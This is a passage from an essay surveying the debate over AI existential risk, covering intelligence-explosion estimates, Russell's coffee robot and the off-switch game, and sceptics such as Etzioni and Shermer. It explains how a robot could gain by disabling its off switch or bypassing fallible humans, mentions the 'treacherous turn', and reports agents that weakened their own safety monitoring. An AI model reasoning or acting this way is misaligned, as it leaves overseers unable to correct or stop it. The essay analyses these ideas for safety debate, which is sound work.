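Chess is also not AI research. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, the estimates of *r* in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* fall on both sides of 1, with very wide margins and poor data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that all such estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some software advances help mainly on very large computers, so *r* might be lower for an AI limited to the chips it already had.

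In November 2026 OpenAI released more direct evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. The record covers 13 models, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

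AI that speeds up AI research would produce a bend like this, but so would other things. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary human research then appeared all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training that the measure doesn't capture. The sevenfold figure is therefore partly due to unusually slow progress on this measure before the bend. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, commented on the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. He had made much the same point to Horgan in 2016, when he said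 that no graph could show when AI would become capable of strong self-improvement.

Erdil, who remains a sceptic, told Patel that the evidence did not justify much confidence in a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips until progress has sped up enormously. He gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Neither Yudkowsky nor anyone since has shown that *k* is above 1. But "preposterous" was the wrong word for something that a leading doubter gives as much as a one-in-five chance. AI companies now treat the possibility as a practical matter. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

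### Russell's coffee robot

Scientific American gave Russell, a professor at Berkeley, a more respectful setting. His article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, ran on its own, and the subheading accurately summarised his warning about machines "whose objectives conflict with our own". The headline was less apt, since Russell dismissed Hollywood's armies of evil, conscious robots as "just silly" in his second paragraph. He also saw benefits in AI, and later in June he wrote a second piece for the magazine on how AI assistants could make millions of people healthier and happier.

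He took the problem from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener warned in 1960 that if people can't easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell's example was a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, failing is worth 0, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. The expected value is 0.95 if the robot leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. To choose the second option, the robot only has to be able to work out that it can't deliver coffee while it is off. It doesn't need to be conscious, fear death or dislike people, and nobody has to give it a survival instinct, which Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun would later say it lacked.

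An actual coffee robot would not disable its off switch, because it can't reason about the switch and because disabling it would take time and effort. The argument applies to machines that plan well enough to foresee interference and can prevent it with little effort. Russell expected a superintelligent machine to be able to do both. He rejected the idea of sealing it behind a firewall and only asking it questions, since nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out even ordinary humans.

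His remedy was three principles:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those values are.
3. It learns about them by observing the choices that people make.

The second principle, which is the original one, makes the robot unsure what people want. This gives it a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person who reaches for it probably knows of something wrong with the plan. The third principle relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which works out someone's goals from their behaviour. A robot that watched a person's mornings would learn how much they value coffee. Nobody has to write down a complete list of values, which Koch had thought impossible, or wait for the brain science he considered necessary for control.

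### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, expressed the argument mathematically. In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot gains 2 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure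 whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*. Blocking some good actions reduces the 9 to 9 − 9*e*, and allowing some bad ones subtracts another 2*e*, so waiting is now worth 9 − 11*e*. That is less than 7 when *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, and above that rate the robot does better by bypassing the human.

Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which had better not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a superintelligent machine's plans might be so complicated that an adult judges them little better than the toddler judges the car's driving, and an error rate of 18% would then be optimistic. (Their own model is kinder to people than a fixed error rate, because it has them err mostly when little is at stake.)

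The robot also tolerates less human error as it learns. Once it is 99% sure that the action is good, it does better by bypassing anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. The third principle therefore gradually reduces the uncertainty that the second one supplies. This does no harm if the robot's confidence is justified. But if it is 99% sure when the true odds are even, and the human errs 3% of the time, it calculates that acting at once is slightly better, and acts. Acting is actually worth −5, while waiting would have been worth about 4.5. Russell wrote that uncertainty "in a way" sidesteps Wiener's problem, but it would be more accurate to say that it replaces that problem with another. Instead of giving the machine exactly the right purpose, its makers have to give it sound judgment about how likely it is to be wrong, and how likely people are.

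Making the robot extremely unsure of everything doesn't get around this, because it then would not know which actions were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. They also assumed that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the mathematics to any pattern of human error and any starting beliefs, and the robot's choice still depends on how these compare.

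AI agents have since interfered with human oversight in practice, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The article covers an October report by OpenAI that agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine tasks. This resembles the coffee robot only partly, at best, because the agents seem to have misread ordinary instructions as permission and OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

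### Russell's own doubts

Russell acknowledged that the three principles left problems unsolved. People are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions are a poor guide to their values. Their values also differ, so a robot that serves many people has to trade one person's off against another's. He added that some people are "just plain evil", and that a robot should neither help nor imitate them. This last point is harder than he made it sound, because a machine that learns values only by watching people needs another standard for deciding whom to ignore.

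He was still fairly optimistic. Machines could learn from the many books and films about what people do and how others react. Companies would also have good commercial reasons to get values right, since a single domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would put the whole industry out of business. That incentive should work for mistakes that customers can see and survive, but it offers much less protection against a machine whose first serious mistake can't be corrected.

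Russell thought there were "probably decades" to prepare, but he objected to researchers who said superintelligence would never come. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One bad prediction doesn't show that sceptics are usually wrong, and it took until 1942 to make a chain reaction work. Ten years have now passed since Russell's estimate. In Patel's debate, Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040, which would make "decades" about right, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

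## Late 2016 to 2018: the sceptics answer

In October 2016, four months after Russell's essay, Scientific American published *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Larry Greenemeier's interview with Oren Etzioni. Etzioni, a researcher who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought worry about AI's existential risk was premature. Greenemeier says near the start that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, formed the institute partly to counter the message that AI could threaten the human race. Asaro's article does not mention his campaigning until much later in the text.

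### Etzioni and the eighth-grade science test

Etzioni thought companies were overselling deep learning, in which layered networks learn patterns from large sets of examples. He called it "unbeatable" where there was plenty of labelled data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from 30 million positions. But a student can't prepare for an exam by going through 30 million old papers marked "successful" or "not successful". He said no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can.

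Etzioni supported this with the results of a contest. His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could take an eighth-grade science test, meant for pupils of about 13. More than 780 teams worked on it for months and none scored above 60%, even though their programs faced only the multiple-choice questions. A program that could answer 46% of the questions and guessed the rest from four options would also score about 60%. Etzioni suspected that the programs understood fewer questions than that. Asked which of a plastic spoon, a wooden fork and an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could simply find that "iron" appears near "electricity" in documents more often than "plastic" does.

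*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) presented the contest as a step towards assessing how close AI was to human-level intelligence. Etzioni estimated that AI was at least 25 years from reaching that level.

He conceded that over a thousand years, or the indefinite future, it was "absolutely" possible that AI could spell doom for the human race. He complained that Hawking, Musk and Gates always said "eventually" or "could", and that the qualifier got lost. That is fair to all three and a reasonable criticism of the headlines. Elsewhere in the interview he put the existential risks "decades away if not centuries away", and he told Inverse in 2016 that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. Russell had said "probably decades". The two men were therefore closer on dates than their headlines suggest,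 and they disagreed mainly about whether a danger decades away deserves much attention now.

Etzioni wanted attention to go to jobs, weapons and discrimination, and he said most about discrimination. A bank's software may never be given an applicant's race but still use zip codes as a substitute for it, which a person would find very hard to detect. He proposed "AI guardians", programs that monitor other programs to make sure they obey the law. He had loans in mind, but the proposal also applies to the control problem. It leaves open who checks the guardian, particularly when the program it monitors is more intelligent.

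### The poll of AI fellows

Etzioni based his 25-year figure on a poll. He told Greenemeier that he had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of AI when there would be a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense". He had actually asked them about superintelligence, which is much harder to achieve. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it.

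The association sent the question to 193 fellows in March 2016, and 80 replied. Nobody expected superintelligence within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 thought it would never come. Etzioni left the 6 out of his summary for Greenemeier. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked "more than 25 years", so the poll can't show that human-level AI was at least 25 years away.

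Etzioni had published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied to that article, rather than to the Scientific American interview, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about dates, not about a threat. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who gave later dates were not worried. Russell was one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same reasoning, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

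Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also said that claims about risk should rest on data, but he didn't explain how data about dates could settle whether AI would be dangerous.

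### How Etzioni's forecast fared

Less than three years later, in September 2019, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that the institute's own program, Aristo, had answered 91.6% of the questions on the eighth-grade test correctly, compared with a best score of 59.3% in 2016. Aristo also scored more than 83% on the end-of-high-school test. But it attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam.

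Clark and colleagues tested whether Aristo was making educated guesses, as Etzioni had said the earlier programs did. A version trained on the answer options alone, without the questions, scored 38%, so the options gave few clues to the correct answer. When they added four wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the program, its scores fell by only about 10%. They concluded that Aristo was using some form of reasoning, though probably not the kind a person uses.

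Aristo combined eight methods but owed most of its performance to language models, which had learned from large amounts of unlabelled text and then trained on thousands of exam questions rather than millions. Etzioni was right about what AI could do in 2016, but wrong to think that the need for labelled examples would hold deep learning back for long. By late 2026 ordinary chatbots could read a whole book, including its diagrams, and explain the answers in their own words, so the 10-year-old no longer has this advantage.

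Etzioni's forecast for human-level AI could still prove right, because his earliest date, 25 years from the interview, is 2041. But that date is now close to the middle estimate of a sceptic like Erdil.

Etzioni was still a sceptic in September 2017, when he wrote a piece on regulation for *The New York Times*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also a sceptic, praised it in an essay that month for arguing against "hysteria" about existential threats (Brooks, 2017). Etzioni later listed signs that human-level AI was coming, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives them as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas, short sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. At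 least one sign has since appeared, as language models have mastered Winograd schemas. Another has partly appeared, with driverless taxis carrying passengers in several cities.

### Shermer's four arguments

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote a regular column for Scientific American. His *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* went online in February 2017 and appeared in the March issue as "Apocalypse AI". Shermer gave the other side a fair amount of space, quoting Yudkowsky on how fast an artificial mind might run and describing the paper-clip maximiser, before giving four reasons for doubt.

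He took the first from the roboticist Alan Winfield, who had listed five things that must happen before there is a problem: people build human-level AI, it comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to pull the plug. Shermer argued that if any step fails, there is no apocalypse. Yudkowsky had used the same rule of probability against Horgan's cyborgs. The rule is sound, but we learn little from the number of steps until somebody estimates how likely each one is. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%.

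Even a 3% chance of human extinction would be alarming. The steps also affect one another, since a superintelligence is the sort of machine that people might fail to unplug. Some steps may be unnecessary, because an AI that never understood its own workings could still become dangerous if human engineers kept improving it.

Shermer's second reason was that AI had developed more slowly than predicted, leaving time to build in checks. He quoted Eric Schmidt of Google, who asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Russell had already answered this in the magazine nine months earlier, complaining that people say it "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". Shermer took comfort from DeepMind's research on a "big red button" for stopping an AI, but DeepMind would have had little reason to study the button if an ordinary off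 switch were enough. He also quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there, a comparison that has weakened as AI has advanced.

Shermer's third reason was that people who fear AI confuse it with human nature. He relied on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who accused them of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and suggested that AI might instead develop "along female lines", with no wish to dominate. Like Charlie Ortiz's similar objection in 2014, this objection applies to the scenario in *The Terminator* but not to the paper-clip maximiser, which Shermer had just described, or to Russell's coffee robot. Expecting AI to develop along female lines also relies on an analogy with human nature.

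Finally, Shermer argued that a computer can't "want" to make paper clips unless it has emotions. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who thought that an AI that wanted anything would live in a world of rewards and punishments, "including punishments from us for behaving badly". But a chess program pursues checkmate without feeling anything, and engineers routinely train software with rewards and penalties that are only numbers. Punishment is also a weak safeguard, because a superintelligence might not expect to be caught and might be able to fight back. This argument is also hard to reconcile with Shermer's third, since he denied there that machines would resemble us but relied here on their being disciplined as we are.

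### The "zero percent" success rate

Shermer ended by citing "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". If he meant predictions of human extinction, the rate had to be zero, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Imagine 100 planets on which somebody predicts extinction. If each prediction has a 1% chance of coming true, about 99 planets will still have a columnist, and all 99 columnists can truthfully report that such predictions have always failed. If each has a 50% chance, about 50 planets will have a columnist, and all 50 can report exactly the same. So the track record looks identical to the survivors whether the danger was small or large. (Shermer could answer that a survivor is more likely to live in the safer set of planets. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may reason that way, but it would be an argument from being alive, not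 from the failure of prophets.)

Many people who have predicted the end of the world gave a date or a cause that we can check, and their mistakes are a good reason to ask for better evidence next time. But Bostrom gave no date, and as Dafoe and Russell pointed out, he wrote that his argument did not depend on AI being on the threshold of a breakthrough.

Shermer concluded that there was "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems". He disagreed with Russell and the signatories of the January 2015 letter about the timetable, but they also wanted people to develop such systems, and the time is useful only if someone does that work.

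### Torres's reply, and Shermer in 2024

Shermer made a longer case in his own magazine, *Skeptic*, in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*. The title omits the "yet" in his Scientific American column's title. The article ran in a special section on AI danger, alongside one on why superintelligence should concern us. *Skeptic*'s readers could therefore compare the two sides in the same issue, while Scientific American ran Shermer's column without an opposing article.

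*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, replied to the longer article. Much of the reply also applies to the column, because Shermer used Pinker and Chorost in both. Émile Torres, who disclosed having written for the Future of Life Institute, replied that AI safety researchers constantly warn against projecting human traits onto machines. Torres answered the claim that wanting requires feelings with the mathematician Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotions to strike its target. The example is a good one because the missile corrects its course when the target moves, and "wanting" doesn't have to mean more than that here.

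Torres answered the argument about slow progress by saying that AIs, unlike cars, can build better versions of themselves. That is a reason to distrust comparisons with the car industry, but it doesn't show that the improvements would keep getting larger. Torres admitted that "no one really knows" how probable an intelligence explosion is. Elsewhere Torres was too confident, saying that expert surveys suggest human-level AI will "almost certainly" arrive this century, when a survey of opinion can't establish that much certainty.

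Shermer has kept his view. In July 2024, well after ChatGPT's release, he gave seven reasons for doubt in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, and repeated Winfield's argument about ifs, Pinker's about alpha males and Chorost's about punishments. One of the newer arguments, also from Pinker, is that the fears depend on people being clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but "so moronic" that they would give it control of the universe without testing it. This overlooks that companies are racing each other and that a capable machine can recognise when it is being tested.

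Shermer also expected plenty of warning before what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". The phrase describes a machine that behaves well only because it is weak, so people would see only good behaviour beforehand. Shermer's view does shift somewhat in the essay, though. He now calls AI "very likely" not an existential threat, and recommends a paper by the Center for AI Safety that includes AIs seeking power and deceiving people among its main risks. He also lists the signatories of a March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. One of them was Koch, who had reviewed Bostrom in 2015.

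### April 2017 to the end of 2018

The record for these months is thin. On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and called for government oversight (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Another popular science magazine, *Discover*, reported experts' reactions within days (Scharping 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*). A search found no similar report in Scientific American, and no review of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark's 2017 book on AI, though either may exist.

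The day before Musk spoke, Scientific American had reprinted *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI* (Hintze, 2017), an essay that Arend Hintze, an AI researcher at Michigan State University, wrote for the website The Conversation. Hintze starts with accidents like Chernobyl, in which small failures combined in a system that nobody fully understood. He then takes up the "nightmare scenario" and asks why a superintelligence should keep us around. He considers appealing to its compassion, but finds it hard to make a good case for humanity given all our wars and pollution, and estimates that we have 50 to 250 years to come up with one. He is unusually frank for a working researcher. But he pictures the machine judging whether we deserve to survive, which would not matter to a paper-clip maximiser.

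That November Horgan returned to the subject on his blog and criticised Koch, who had called in *The Wall Street Journal* for a "crash program" of brain implants to help people keep up with AI. In *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, Horgan (2017) objected that hackers might get into the implants, and that nobody knew enough about how the brain encodes information to build them. Koch's remedy in 2015 had been a science of human intelligence, so he had become more impatient. He also told Horgan that machines outsmarting people was "something to worry about".

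Other bloggers were dismissive. When the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned about AI in *The Atlantic* in June 2018, one responded with a post titled *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*. Its subheading referred to famous people's "misinformed pronouncements".

An undated post, *The Erosion of Reality*, is more thoughtful. It suggests that intelligence may follow an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off. In Yudkowsky's terms, *k* would start above 1 and later fall below it. That is entirely possible, but people would be safe only if the curve flattened soon enough, and the author admits not knowing where on it we are. The author's main fear was of "comparatively dumb AIs" that fake voices, videos and whole news stories, and that forecast has proved very accurate.

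Hawking died in March 2018. Scientific American's *Life of a Legend* covers his work on black holes and his appearances on *The Simpsons*, but not his warnings about AI.

### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a better version of Shermer's third argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a post for Scientific American's blog network. They argue that intelligence is only a means to a goal, and that animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. AI never went through natural selection, they say, so it has no survival instinct and will serve "whatever goals we set for it". Bostrom agrees that intelligence can serve any goal, and that is what worries him. Zador and LeCun do not address Russell's coffee robot, which needs no survival instinct. They also cite Asimov's first law with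 approval, without mentioning Koch's 2015 objections to it. Some AI has in fact evolved, since Hintze bred his digital creatures by letting the best performers reproduce. He hoped to reach human-level intelligence that way one day.
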